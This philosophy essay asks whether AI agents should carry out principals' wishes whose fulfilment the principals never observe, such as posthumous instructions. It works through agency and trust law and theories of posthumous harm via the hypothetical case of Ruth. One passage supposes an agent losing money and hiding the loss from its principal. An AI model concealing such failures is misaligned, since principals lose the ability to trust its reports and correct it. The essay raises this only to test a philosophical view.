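# Should AI agents carry out wishes whose fulfilment their principals will never observe?

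## Instructions that outlive the person who gave them

People often give instructions whose results they will never see. A will takes effect only after its author dies, and someone who expects to lose her memory may decide years ahead how others should spend her money. A healthy person may arrange something and ask never to hear of it again. All of these people have an unobserved wish, meaning one whose fulfilment or failure they will never experience or learn of. Relatives, lawyers and banks have carried out such wishes for centuries, while philosophers have disagreed about whether anyone owes this to the absent person. The same question now arises for AI systems because they have begun to spend money on people's behalf.

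In a hypothetical case, Ruth gives an AI agent control of some money, along with four instructions. While she lives, the agent is to send funds to her estranged brother and never report back to her. After her death, it is to destroy her diaries unread. It is also to fund a scholarship in her name every year, forever, and to pay her grandson an allowance, but only while he lives in the family house.

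Ruth gets no feedback on any of these instructions. If the brother's money goes to the wrong account, or the scholarship lapses in its twelfth year, she will not know to complain. The instructions differ a good deal in other respects.

| Instruction | Ruth's situation | What the agent has to do | Effect on living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | Alive, and able to change her mind | Make payments until she dies | He gains, and nobody has to do anything in return |
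| Diaries | Dead | One act | Next to none, though would-be readers lose their chance |
| Scholarship | Dead | Pay every year without end | Students gain, but the money stays tied to one use |
| Grandson | Dead | Pay for as long as he meets the condition | He loses the allowance if he moves |

In the case of the brother's payments, Ruth is alive but will never know whether they are made, so if they do nothing for her, that cannot be because she is dead. In the case of the diaries, she has died and hardly anyone alive gains from the destruction, so any reason to destroy them has to come from Ruth herself or from what the agent undertook to do. Franz Kafka likewise trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives because Brod refused. Hu and Long (2026) recall the case in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a speculative design for AI executors that no one has yet put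 into operation.

The scholarship is a poor test at first, since an agent could pay it purely for the students' sake. It becomes a good test once the same money would do more for students if the agent spent it another way, because Ruth's wish is then the only reason to keep paying the scholarship. In the case of the grandson's allowance, obeying Ruth leaves a living person worse off.

Ruth's arrangement is close to products already on sale. In November 2026 OpenAI released a payment tool that lets its agents buy things for a user, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), each purchase goes through a security check and needs the user's approval. The need for approval may change, as Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that the company expects users eventually to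 delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that the approval step will not last and should not, because an agent that must ask every time is only a faster checkout button. Wagman predicts that people will approve instructions instead of individual transactions. Three of Ruth's four instructions would have to work this way, because she will be dead when the agent carries them out. In Wagman's example of what can then go wrong, an agent books a family holiday for the wrong weekend at a hotel far from the beach, with every payment properly authorized. The family discovers the mistakes, but Ruth could not discover any made after her death. Wagman also proposes that instructions should list the conditions under which an agent must come back and ask. After Ruth's death the agent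 would have nobody to ask, and during her life a question about her brother's payments would often amount to the report she did not want.

### Principals, executors and trustees

A principal is the person an agent acts for and takes instructions from. The term comes from the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a standard summary of the American rules, defines agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

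An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps on a principal's behalf. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, looked for four properties rather than choosing among researchers' various definitions. A system had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things in the world through its tools, and cope with loosely specified tasks. The independence required for inclusion still left critical decisions to the principal, so an agent acting for Ruth after her death would need more independence.

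"Agent" also means less in computer science than in law. Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that a human agent agrees to take the role, owes the principal loyalty and can face financial or criminal penalties for misconduct. A software agent cannot face such penalties. In both fields, instructions never cover everything. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal wants a document sent by overnight mail but does not name a carrier. The law gives a human agent implied authority to fill the gap in whatever way the agent reasonably thinks the task requires. "A yearly scholarship" leaves much larger gaps (how much, in what subject, and what to do if the college closes), and most of them will appear after Ruth has died.

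By then an ordinary agent would have no authority left. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal's death ends the agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it. Permanent loss of mental capacity does the same, unless a written document provides otherwise. A human agent hired on these terms could pay Ruth's brother but never start on the other three instructions.

People use wills and trusts to leave instructions that outlive them. In a will, the person making it (the testator) sets out what should happen to their estate, which is their property, money and possessions, and the executor carries it out. The Law Commission's *Updating the law about wills* (2025) explains that a will has effect only after death and that the testator can cancel it at any time before then. The commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, wants the law to support people's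 freedom to choose what happens to their estates. It would let courts follow a dead person's clear wishes even when the document breaks the formal rules.

A trust suits instructions that go on for years. The settlor puts property into the trust and sets its terms. The trustee, a person or a company, legally owns the property and must manage it by those terms, and the beneficiary is whoever the trust is meant for. Trustees can be replaced while the trust continues. Ruth's diaries are therefore a job for an executor, while the scholarship and the allowance need a trustee. The law limits how long such arrangements may last.

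### What an unobserved wish could do for Ruth

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or merely useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three standard families: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. These families imply different conclusions about Ruth's case.

According to hedonism, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The dead feel neither, so hedonism rules out posthumous harm, meaning events after a person's death that are bad for that person. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, counts this as a point in hedonism's favour for anyone who already finds the idea of such harm suspect. The same reasoning applies to the money the brother receives. Ruth is alive when he gets it, but she never hears of it, so it adds nothing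 to her well-being. Giving the instructions may well comfort her, but that comfort depends only on her expecting the agent to act. She would have all of it even if the agent deleted the instructions an hour later. Fred Feldman has described a less pure hedonism on which a pleasure's value depends partly on whether the thing enjoyed is true. Ruth's comfort could be worth more to her on that version if the agent does burn the diaries.

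Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a person's life goes better when what they want comes about, whether or not they know it. In its unrestricted form, it gives Ruth a stake in all four instructions. Most of its defenders think this form counts too many desires, and the usual reason is a case from Derek Parfit. He imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger was cured. It is hard to believe that the cure made Parfit's life go better. He recommended counting only desires about oneself or one's own life. Ruth's wish about her diaries passes that test, and her wish for a scholarship in her name probably does, but her wish about her brother's finances seems to be about him.

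Heathwood describes another repair that counts aims instead of desires. Parfit only hoped that the stranger would recover, whereas someone who makes a wish known has done something to bring it about. By that standard, all four of Ruth's wishes qualify, because she has provided the money and given the orders. Mark Overvold, himself a desire theorist, instead counted only desires for events that cannot happen at a time unless the person exists at that time. His version excludes everything the agent does after Ruth's death, and arguably the payments to the brother too, since he could receive money whether or not she was alive.

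Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whatever they feel or want. Knowledge and friendship are common entries. The implications for Ruth depend on the list. Suppose that false belief is among the bad things, and that Ruth dies convinced that the scholarship will continue. If the agent never pays it, her life contained one more false belief, and so one more bad thing, than if the agent had paid. Heathwood makes the same point with an actor who dies wrongly expecting a director to win next year's Oscar. Aristotle suggested weightier items. He thought that honours and dishonours, and the good or bad fortunes of one's children and descendants, seem to matter even for a dead man. If descendants' fortunes are on the list, the agent can make things worse for Ruth by doing exactly what she asked, for example if the allowance keeps her grandson in a town where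 he cannot find work.

Heathwood doubts that we can simply settle which theory is true and then apply it to the dead. There is no consensus on the right theory, and people's conclusions about posthumous harm are part of the evidence for choosing one. Overvold, for example, narrowed his theory because he found it incredible that people could benefit after death.

### Benefit, duty and enforcement

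Even if philosophers agreed about well-being, the agent would still not know what to do, because a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Whether fulfilment is good for the principal, whether the agent is obliged to act, and whether the law should enforce the instruction are questions that need separate answers.

In 1981, Ernest Partridge denied that anyone can harm the dead but accepted that people can wrong them. Heathwood's example of a man who wants cremation but whose survivors bury him makes this distinction more plausible. The survivors may have broken a promise, violated his rights or used his property without his consent. Any of these could explain what is wrong with the burial without assuming that it was bad for him. Conversely, it might be good for Ruth if her grandson stayed in the house, but it would not follow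 that the agent should use her money to keep him there.

Legal enforcement involves different considerations from moral obligation. Many promises are morally binding even though no court would hear a case about them. A legislature might enforce wills without holding any view about the dead, because living people plan better when they can expect others to follow their wills.

In the American Law Institute's account of agency law, an agent has a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit and a separate duty to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. In ordinary business the two seldom diverge for long, because a principal who dislikes the results changes the instructions. Ruth cannot do that if she never sees the results. If hedonism is true, an agent that pays her brother follows her instructions perfectly but does nothing for her benefit.

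Four positions compete over what such an agent should do:

- Getting what one wanted is good for a person even if they never feel it, so the agent has a reason to act for the principal's own sake.
- Nothing that happens after a person's death can be good or bad for that person, so the agent cannot benefit a dead principal by obeying.
- Unobserved wishes bind through promises, rights and the reliance of living people, whether or not their fulfilment benefits the principal.
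- The dead should not govern the living, so dead-hand control, meaning control by a dead person's instructions over property or people now living, needs limits however clear the wish was.

Only the first two contradict each other outright. Partridge denied posthumous harm but believed in posthumous wrongs, and someone who thinks the scholarship is good for Ruth may still want it to end after a century. People who deny that the dead can benefit would also disagree about Ruth's brother. Some think nobody can benefit from what they never experience, so they must say that his payments do nothing for Ruth even now. Others object only that the dead no longer exist, and they can accept that the payments are good for her until she dies.

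## The view that fulfilment is good for the principal even if never felt

People who think an agent can benefit Ruth after her death usually begin with cases about the living. If her brother's money can be good for her although she never hears of it, then her unawareness after death is no reason to deny that the scholarship is good for her too. Philosophers call this the argument from unfelt harm, where an unfelt harm is an event that is bad for a person though it never affects their experience. Aristotle alluded to the argument and Joel Feinberg revived it in 1974. Heathwood puts it in two premises:

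1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on their experience.
2. If that is possible, an event that occurs after a person's death can also be bad for them.

It follows that events after a person's death can harm them and, by the same reasoning, benefit them. This gives an agent a reason to act for the principal's own sake. Luper (2018), in *The moral standing of the dead*, argues that later events can still advance or hinder dead people's interests, and that the dead therefore have moral standing.

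The first premise denies the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can be good or bad for people unless it affects what they experience. An event affects a person's experience if that experience would have been different without it, even if the person never learns of the event. Feinberg imagined someone libelling him, without his knowledge, among people whose good opinion he valued. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out that the libel might still have effects that Feinberg would feel, such as lost work, even if he never traced them to their cause. A proper test needs a case in which the event never affects the person's experience. The case of Ruth's brother qualifies only if neither his gratitude nor his poverty ever affects what she experiences.

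### Cases against the experience requirement

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) describes a man whose friends betray him, mock him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face, but who never suffers for it. If what you don't know can't hurt you, none of this is a misfortune for him, and an executor who ignores a dead man's wishes does not injure him either.

Nagel objects that people who discover a betrayal are unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. The experience requirement reverses this explanation, so that betrayal is bad only because discovering it makes people unhappy. That makes the unhappiness hard to understand, since nothing bad had happened before the discovery for them to be unhappy about. Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, adds that a man who discovers his friends were pretending would wish they had been real friends, not that they had kept up the pretence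 a little longer.

A defender of the requirement can agree that the man has a complaint but deny that it is about harm. A blog post, *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017), argues that a wife who has a secret affair wrongs her husband but does not harm him if he never finds out. It compares wronging people to remembering them, which we can do whether or not they are around, and harming them to kicking them, which we can do only when they are. This is a good answer to Nagel's example, because all the friends in it behave badly, and our disapproval of them could easily affect our judgment of how the man is doing.

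Shelly Kagan extended the example to a whole life. His deceived businessman dies content, wrongly believing that his family loves him and that his business is sound. David Boonin, whose book *Dead Wrong* (2019) is the fullest recent defence of the view that people can be harmed after death, compares two lives that feel the same from the inside. Bob's partner, Carol, secretly cheats on him, while Rob's life is identical except that his partner is faithful (Timmerman 2022, *David Boonin*, a review of the book). Boonin also uses a "crib test", which asks which life we would wish for a baby in its crib. Anyone who chooses Rob's life for the baby's own sake has accepted that an unfelt event can affect well-being.

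Kagan was more cautious about what his example proved. He asked how something could benefit a person without altering them, and he distinguished how well off a person is from how well their life goes. The businessman could then be as well off as he felt, even though his life went less well. Dees accepts this distinction and applies it to the dead. In 1972 a man damaged Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer, more than 400 years after Michelangelo's death. Dees thinks later events can mar a life in the same way, even though the person who lived it no longer has any well-being to lose. On this view, an agent could still have reason to respect Ruth's wishes, but the reason would concern how well her life goes and not her welfare. People who care only about welfare could reasonably ask why that should matter to them.

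In Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, a machine stimulates a person's brain so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they are really floating in a tank. Many people judge that they would be better off in a real life than in a life on the machine that felt exactly the same. This judgment is harder to dismiss as a reaction to wrongdoing, because a person could enter the tank by choice, without anyone betraying them. If the judgment is correct, something besides experience contributes to well-being, though the example leaves open whether that is getting what one wants, achieving things or being in touch with reality.

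Defenders of the requirement reply that such judgments are unreliable, and surveys by some experimental philosophers seem to support this reply. But Boonin points out that the survey questions said anyone who left the machine would lose their memories, which gave respondents an extra reason to stay. In Dees's variant, Robin connects Reginald to the machine without his knowledge, and Reginald lives out a pleasant illusion that includes a Nobel Prize. This avoids the issue of leaving, because Reginald never has to choose anything. However, the variant brings back a wrongdoer, so it is weaker than Nozick's original against someone who suspects that we are confusing being harmed with being wronged.

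Other philosophers accept that Nagel's man is worse off but try to tie the harm to experience. Harry Silverstein says that the betrayal affects the man because he could have discovered it. This would cover Ruth's brother but exclude everything after her death. John Martin Fischer replied with cases in which discovery is impossible but the betrayal seems just as bad. James Stacey Taylor suggests instead that the betrayal harms the man because he would have lived differently had he known. Dees objects that this counts far too many things as harms. It would mean that a schoolfriend who secretly liked him harmed him by keeping quiet, if he would have dated the friend had he known.

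A hedonist can also reverse the argument. Ernest Partridge and, more recently, Ben Bramble start from the conviction that nothing can harm the dead and use it to support the experience requirement. This reasoning is just as valid, so the argument from unfelt harm will not persuade people who are more confident that the dead cannot be harmed than that the deceived businessman is unfortunate.

The experience requirement has an uncomfortable consequence for delegation, though. Suppose the agent loses the money meant for Ruth's brother and hides the loss from her. The requirement implies that the loss is not bad for Ruth and that only a confession could hurt her. Dees describes a similar case in which a dying woman does not know that her charming son is a cocaine addict who has lost his job. Whether to tell her is surely a hard question, but the requirement makes it easy as far as her own good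 is concerned, because only telling her could make her life worse.

### From the living to the dead

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives the best-known argument that if unfelt harm is possible, the dead can be harmed too. He imagines being an exile who can never learn what happens to his children. The exile tried hard to bring them up well, but partly through his mistakes one becomes unemployable, another has a breakdown and a third turns to petty theft. Being a successful parent was among the things he wanted most, and he failed without knowing it. Parfit thinks this is bad for the exile. He then supposes that the children's lives go wrong only after their father has died. He argues that the death only makes it certain that the father will never know, and we had already decided that his not knowing was irrelevant.

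Nagel makes the same point when he says that for certain purposes we can regard time as just another type of distance. Scarre (2013), in *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, illustrates it with Priam, the king of Troy, who lived to see the Greeks destroy his city and kill his children. Suppose Priam had died while the Greek fleet was still at sea and nobody in Troy suspected anything. He would have escaped the grief, but it would be strange to conclude that everything had gone well for him.

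Parfit's argument succeeds only if death makes no relevant difference except that the person cannot know the outcome. Critics say that death also ends the person's existence, and most defenders reply that the harm is to the person who was once alive.

### Getting what one wanted

The argument from unfelt harm does not explain why unfelt events can be bad for people. The most common explanation is the desire-frustration account, which Feinberg (in *Harm to Others*, 1984), George Pitcher, Steven Luper and Boonin all defend in some form. On this account, a state of affairs that comes about after someone's death harms them when, and because, it frustrates a desire of theirs. People can want things to happen after they die, so later events can go against what they wanted.

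Boonin opens his book with the case of the painter Clyfford Still, who spent most of his career trying to ensure that his work would either stay together in a single museum or remain locked away from the public. He got his wish about thirty years after his death. Boonin thinks this was good for Still, and that selling the roughly 2,400 works around the world would have been bad for him.

One can accept the desire-frustration account without thinking that only desires matter to well-being. On this account, frustrating a desire is enough to harm someone, but other things may harm them too. Someone who believes in a list of objective goods could therefore accept it by adding "getting what one wants" to the list. Desire-satisfaction theory, as a complete theory of well-being, implies that nothing except the frustration of a desire is bad in itself for a person. Its critics reply that ignorance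 or loneliness could be bad even for someone who had no wish to avoid them.

Boonin argues for the importance of desires by elimination. He claims that Carol harms Bob, then rejects other explanations of the harm, such as that she gives him false beliefs or deprives him of something objectively good. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, doubts that Boonin can exclude them all, since an honest relationship may be good for Bob whether or not he wants one. Chan also notes that this hardly threatens Boonin's conclusion, because many objective goods can also be damaged after death. Timmerman has a more serious reservation. He thinks the argument will mostly persuade people who already share Boonin's judgments about cases like Bob's, and that perhaps no argument can persuade the others.

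Scarre uses an invented painter, Vin Gough, to raise a different difficulty. Gough longs for critical acclaim, never receives it and dies poor and miserable. Later generations pay millions for his pictures. The desire-frustration account seems to imply that his life went better than he thought, yet fame after death did nothing to relieve his misery. Scarre answers that well-being has subjective and objective parts, and that Gough's misery dominates our view of him. He then changes the example so that the painter cares little about recognition in his lifetime and works for a posterity that he trusts to appreciate him. It is then much easier to believe that the later acclaim is good for him.

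For an agent, it matters exactly what the principal wanted. Payments made after Ruth's death can still fulfil her wish if she founded the scholarship so that students could have an education she never had, but they come too late if she founded it hoping that her neighbours would admire her.

### Goods that do not depend on wanting

Objective accounts explain posthumous harm without relying on desires. Aristotle's examples, dishonour and the misfortunes of descendants, did not depend on the dead man having wanted to avoid them. Immanuel Kant wrote that someone who repeats an evil falsehood about him in a hundred years' time injures him now. More recently, Barbara Baum Levenbook argued in *Welfare and Harm After Death* (2013) that events can affect a person's welfare beyond the limits of that person's existence. As Heathwood explains, her central claim is that degradation is bad in itself for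 the person degraded. Her first example is a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma, which is bad for her even if she never experiences anything as a result. Levenbook argues that abusing a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is in the same way.

The example is powerful whether or not the woman in the coma had ever formed a wish on the subject. Someone might still say that the abuser wrongs her without making her worse off, as with Nagel's false friends, but few people will find that easy to believe in her case.

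Peter Railton's objection applies to objective goods in general. He argued that something is good in itself for a person only if they would find it at least somewhat compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware, because a good that could never engage them in this way would be alien to them. Most people would care about degradation if they thought about it, so for them it passes Railton's test. Ridicule is less clear, because some people sincerely do not mind what others say about them after they are gone.

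The objection matters especially when someone else is acting for the absent person. If lasting literary achievement is on the list of objective goods, Max Brod could have said that he benefited Kafka by publishing the manuscripts Kafka had asked him to burn. An agent with the same list might publish Ruth's diaries for her own good. Objective accounts therefore support the idea that an agent can benefit the dead, but give much less support to the idea that following their instructions is what benefits them.

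### Which desires count

The desire-frustration account avoids that problem, but people want some very odd things. John Rawls imagines a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass on various lawns. Parfit adds that the man could have made great progress in applied mathematics, and describes another person whose strongest wish is to cause as much pain as possible without being detected. It is hard to accept that such people's lives go better the more they get what they want. In Scarre's example, a committed Nazi raises his children to share his devotion to Hitler, and they remain devoted long after he has died.

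One solution, which David Papineau favours, is to exclude desires for things that are not worth wanting. Heathwood observes that this does not weaken the case for posthumous harm, since most wishes about funerals, families and property are respectable. The restriction would be awkward for an AI agent to apply, though, because the agent would have to judge which of its principal's wishes were worth having, and a dead principal could not contest the judgment. A simpler option for the immoral cases is to accept that the Nazi's success is good for him but deny that anyone should help bring it about, because other people's interests matter more.

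Parfit's ill stranger raises a different problem. Parfit's desire that the stranger recover is unobjectionable, but the recovery, which he never learns about, does not seem to benefit him. It seems to have too little to do with his life. His ignorance alone does not explain the problem, since the exile never learns of his children's failures either. Parfit's solution, which he calls the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life.

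This restriction must be applied carefully, because almost any wish can be reworded to be about oneself. The exile might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit compares this to saying that Confucius changes whenever someone cuts himself shaving. It becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later got that cut, but nothing has really happened to him. Parfit therefore does not count it as bad for the exile if an avalanche kills one of his children, but does if the children fail because of how the exile raised them.

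Heathwood (2020) argues in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that the restriction excludes too much. Many sports fans want their team to win as strongly as they want anything for themselves, and a victory seems to be a good thing in their lives. Boonin's looser version counts any desire whose object is "relevant" to the person's life. That could include the team, but it is hard to say what counts as relevant without deciding each case by intuition.

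Counting aims instead of desires gives a clearer test, which is whether the person did anything to bring the result about. In a case of Luper's, a researcher spends years working to find a cure for lung cancer within a decade, and dies before someone finds it. The cure is good for her if we count aims, but if we count only desires about her own life, the cure itself is not good for her, though having contributed to it might be. Counting aims does not make a team's win good for the sports fan, however, because the fan only watches.

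The two restrictions disagree about what Ruth gains from her scholarship. Her wish to be a benefactor, and to have her name on the award, is about her own life, but her wish that the students do well is not. So if the agent quietly dropped her name but kept paying the same students, the own-life restriction would imply that she had lost most of what she gained from it. On the other restriction, if her aim was to educate students, she would keep most of the gain, because most of that aim would still be succeeding. The disagreement would be sharper if the scholarship were anonymous.

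Aims seem to fit philanthropy better, but AI agents make them suspiciously easy to acquire. Luper's researcher gave years of her life to her aim, whereas a person with an agent can turn a passing hope into an aim by typing a sentence. If Parfit had told an agent to send the stranger some money for treatment and then forgotten about it, the cure would apparently have become good for Parfit. A defender could reply that aims matter in proportion to what people invest in them. The scholarship Ruth pays for out of her own savings would then keep most of its value for her, while an instruction in which she invested nothing would keep very little.

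### What the view implies for Ruth

| Instruction | If only desires about her own life count | If only her aims count |
|---|---|---|
| Brother | Good for her if she wants to make amends, but not if she only wants him to have money | Good for her |
| Diaries | Good for her | Good for her |
| Scholarship | Good for her as its founder and namesake | Good for her as long as it does what she set it up to do |
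| Grandson | Depends on whether the wish is about her or about him | Good for her if he stays |

For anyone who rejects the experience requirement, the payments to Ruth's brother are the easiest of the four to count as good for her, because she is alive when he receives them. Whether they are more like the exile's efforts as a parent or Parfit's sympathy for the stranger depends on her motive.

Ruth's wish about her diaries satisfies both restrictions, and Papineau's as well, because it concerns her own private writing and is not shameful. Boonin's general advice is to treat cases about the dead like parallel cases about living people who will never find out. Someone who thinks it would be bad for the living Ruth if a visitor secretly read her diaries should therefore want the agent to destroy them.

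The scholarship raises a problem because it is supposed to continue forever. Kultgen imagines a woman called Rosa, who dies at a hundred after a wonderful life. She has one weak wish left, that people should only ever speak well of her. Her neighbours start a cult that denounces her every day for thousands of years. If each denunciation harms her slightly, the total harm will eventually outweigh everything good in her life, and her life will not have been worth living. Kultgen finds this so implausible that he rejects posthumous harm altogether. Ruth's scholarship would lead to a similar result if she were harmed again every year it was not awarded.

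It seems better for a defender to say that Ruth wanted each year's award to some degree, and that there is a limit to how much one wish can improve or worsen a life, although that limit needs its own defence. If a desire could fail only once, the first missed payment would do all the harm, and an agent that missed the twelfth year would have no reason, as far as Ruth's good is concerned, to resume in the thirteenth.

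The allowance for Ruth's grandson shows that an agent can follow an instruction without giving the principal what she wanted. Ruth presumably attached the condition because she wanted him to stay in the house, and Boonin's main principle counts only desires for things wanted for their own sake. If her grandson moves out for good, that wish has already failed. Cutting off the money at that point follows her instruction, but it does not benefit her unless she also wanted him to go without the money.

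The view gives the agent only one reason among others to carry out the wish. Chan mentions the old cemeteries of Paris, which were overflowing by the late 1700s. The dead would probably have objected to having their bones dug up and displayed in the Catacombs, but the living badly needed the space. Boonin suggests weighing such reasons by the strength of the desires behind them, so a grandson's strong desire to leave could outweigh his grandmother's mild preference that he stay. Chan finds this suggestion too brief to settle hard cases.

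## The view that nothing after death can be good or bad for the person who died

If there is no afterlife, Ruth's death not only prevents her from finding out what her agent is doing but also ends her existence, and many philosophers conclude that the agent then has nobody left to benefit. Some of them agree with Nagel that false friends are a misfortune for a man who never finds out about them, but that man is still alive.

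The argument goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC). He held that death is nothing to us, because it has not arrived while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has. Heathwood points out that the same reasoning applies to everything that happens after death. A person can accept this reasoning about later events and still think that dying is bad. On the leading account, death is bad for people if they would otherwise have had a better life, and that comparison does not involve anything that happens after they die. In *Posthumous harms* (2008), Christopher Belshaw separates the question of whether death is bad for the person who dies from the question of whether later events can be, and finds it surprising that so many philosophers expect the two to have the same answer. A sceptic can therefore say that death was a terrible loss for Ruth, and that nothing her agent does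 afterwards can add to the loss or make up for it.

### The missing subject

Sceptics usually rely on the existence requirement, the claim that something can be bad in itself for a person at a time only if they exist at that time. This still allows an event that happens before a person exists to be bad for them because of its later effects. In an example of Heathwood's, a company dumps toxic waste near the place where a boy called Jules will be born two years later. If Jules falls ill, the dumping was bad for him, but only because it caused an illness at a time when he did exist. Nothing the agent does after Ruth's death can cause her an illness or a disappointment, so the existence requirement seems to rule out posthumous harm completely.

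The difficulty is easier to see if we ask for a date. Suppose the agent stops paying for the scholarship in its twelfth year, and suppose this is bad for Ruth. When is it bad for her? In the twelfth year there is no Ruth, and while she was alive nobody had missed a payment. Heathwood turns the puzzle into a dilemma:

1. If an event after someone's death harms them, the harm falls either after their death or before it.
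2. It cannot fall after their death, because they no longer exist.
3. It cannot fall before their death, because the event would then have to cause something in the past.
4. So no event after someone's death can harm them.

Defenders of posthumous harm have four replies.

| Reply | Step it denies | When the harm falls | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living person was worse off all along | 3 | While they had the wish | Pitcher, Feinberg, Luper |
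| The harm has no date | 1 | At no particular time | Nagel, writing about death itself |
| Something outlasts the living person and takes the harm | 2 | After death | Sperling, and Frugé at first |
| Nobody needs to exist at the time | 2 | After death | Baber, and Frugé later |

### Was Ruth worse off all along?

Most defenders of posthumous harm say, as George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg did in 1984, that the victim is the person who was once alive. Scarre thinks critics often misread Pitcher and Feinberg, who agreed that a dead person cannot suffer anything and claimed only that the event responsible for a harm can come after death.

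Heathwood uses the case of Mia to explain how this could work. Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last, but five years later she gives in and smokes another. Her lapse makes it true that the earlier cigarette was not her last, but it has no effect on that cigarette. Her announcement was a claim about the future, so whether it was true depended on what she did later.

Wishes about the future work in the same way. While Ruth is alive, she wants the scholarship to continue forever. Whether that wish is frustrated depends on what the agent does later. According to the desire-frustration account, anyone with a frustrated wish is worse off, to some extent, while they have it. So if the agent stops paying, Ruth was already worse off when she gave the instruction, although nobody could have known. Feinberg wrote that a man in this position "was playing a losing game" from the time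 he committed himself to his cause.

Sceptics object that being worse off is unlike being the last of something. One of the most thorough sceptics is James Stacey Taylor, whose book *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* is reviewed under the same title by Olick (2013). Taylor accepts that later events can change how we should describe the dead. If investigators prove after a man's death that he committed a murder, we can say that he was a murderer all along. But Taylor thinks that harming someone means causing them to be worse off, and that later events cannot cause anything in a life that has finished.

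Heathwood replies that no further causation is needed. Everyone agrees that the agent's failure makes Ruth's earlier wish frustrated, and the desire-frustration account then implies that she was worse off for having it. I think this answers the charge of backward causation, but it will not persuade Taylor, a hedonist who denies that a frustrated wish is bad for anyone unless it affects their experience. The dispute about causation is therefore the old dispute about the experience requirement, and step 3 gives little reason for concern to someone who has already rejected that requirement.

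Joan Callahan objected in 1987 that the reply makes people blameworthy too early. If a negligent mortician buries a man who wanted cremation, and the man was harmed while he was alive, the mortician would seem to be blameworthy years before doing anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti answered that blame can begin with the act even if the harm came earlier. An operator who lets Ruth's agent fail in 2060 would be at fault from 2060, whenever her loss occurred.

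A more troubling objection concerns the wellbeing of living people. Ott, in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, imagines twin sisters, born in 1960 and equally healthy. A gardening accident will paralyse one of them in 2015. Ott argues that if future events can make a person worse off now, one baby is already worse off than the other. Feinberg could reply that the harm starts only when a person acquires the interest that will fail, and babies have no plans for their fifties. This reply works for the infants but not for the sisters at twenty, when both go dancing every weekend and want to stay active for life. On the Pitcher–Feinberg view, one of them is already faring worse. Defenders can add that most of the harm of paralysis comes in 2015 and afterwards, which makes the result less extreme but still odd.

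Ott also claims that the view requires determinism, because the scholarship's failure must already be certain if it is to harm Ruth in her lifetime. But the view requires only that it is already true in her lifetime that the scholarship will fail, and a free choice in 2060 could make that true. Even philosophers who deny that there are such truths about the future can say that Ruth's wish becomes frustrated when the payments stop.

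Ott also objects that if future events can harm us, past ones should be able to as well. He wants innocent people not to be killed, so Hitler apparently harmed him by committing murders before Ott was born. Defenders of the desire-frustration account can answer this, because most of them already limit which desires count. Ott's wish fails Parfit's restriction because it is not about his own life, and it fails the test that counts only aims because he never did anything to fulfil it.

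The remaining problem is that the benefit comes at a strange time. Luper, who supports the view, admits that people do not usually think they have got what they want until it happens. If the agent pays for a student in 2060, it is odd to say that this was good for Ruth in 2026. Dating the benefit to the event instead of the wish avoids this, but Heathwood shows that it has strange results even for the living. Fabienne becomes a baseball fan and, looking back, wishes that the Los Angeles Dodgers had won the 2018 World Series. Dating the harm to the event implies that their defeat was bad for her in 2018, when she did not care about baseball. Purves (2020), in *Desire satisfaction, death, and time*, proposes that some events benefit or harm people only at a combination of separate moments. In Ruth's case, the combination would include moments when she no longer exists, so this compromise does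 not fully satisfy the existence requirement either.

### Harm without a date, or without a person

Nagel suggested that a person has a definite place in time but that the good and bad things that befall them need not. This appeals to anyone who believes that some harms do not depend on wishes. If ridicule is bad even for someone who never minded it, we cannot date the harm to the time when they wished not to be ridiculed, because they had no such wish. Scarre finds a similar idea in Kant's remark about slander a hundred years from now, and observes that a harm outside time would seem to be a harm at every time, including the days of the dinosaurs.

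However, many harms plainly have dates. A headache, for example, is bad for us while it hurts. A defender could say that only harms that don't affect experience are timeless, but when people ridicule a living man behind his back, it is natural to say the harm occurs when they do it. The defender could then say that ridicule has a date only if its victim is alive. Heathwood allows that this is coherent but finds it suspiciously convenient, and that criticism seems right.

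Other philosophers look for something that still exists after death and can be harmed. In the 1970s Feinberg proposed that the person's interests are what is harmed, but he later gave this up because it treated each interest as a little person. Daniel Sperling proposed a "Human Subject" that always exists but has no physical existence. In *Permanent Value*, Frugé proposes that the person continues after death as an abstract object, existing roughly the way a number does. Frugé wanted something permanent, which ruled out the corpse and the social practices through which people remember someone.

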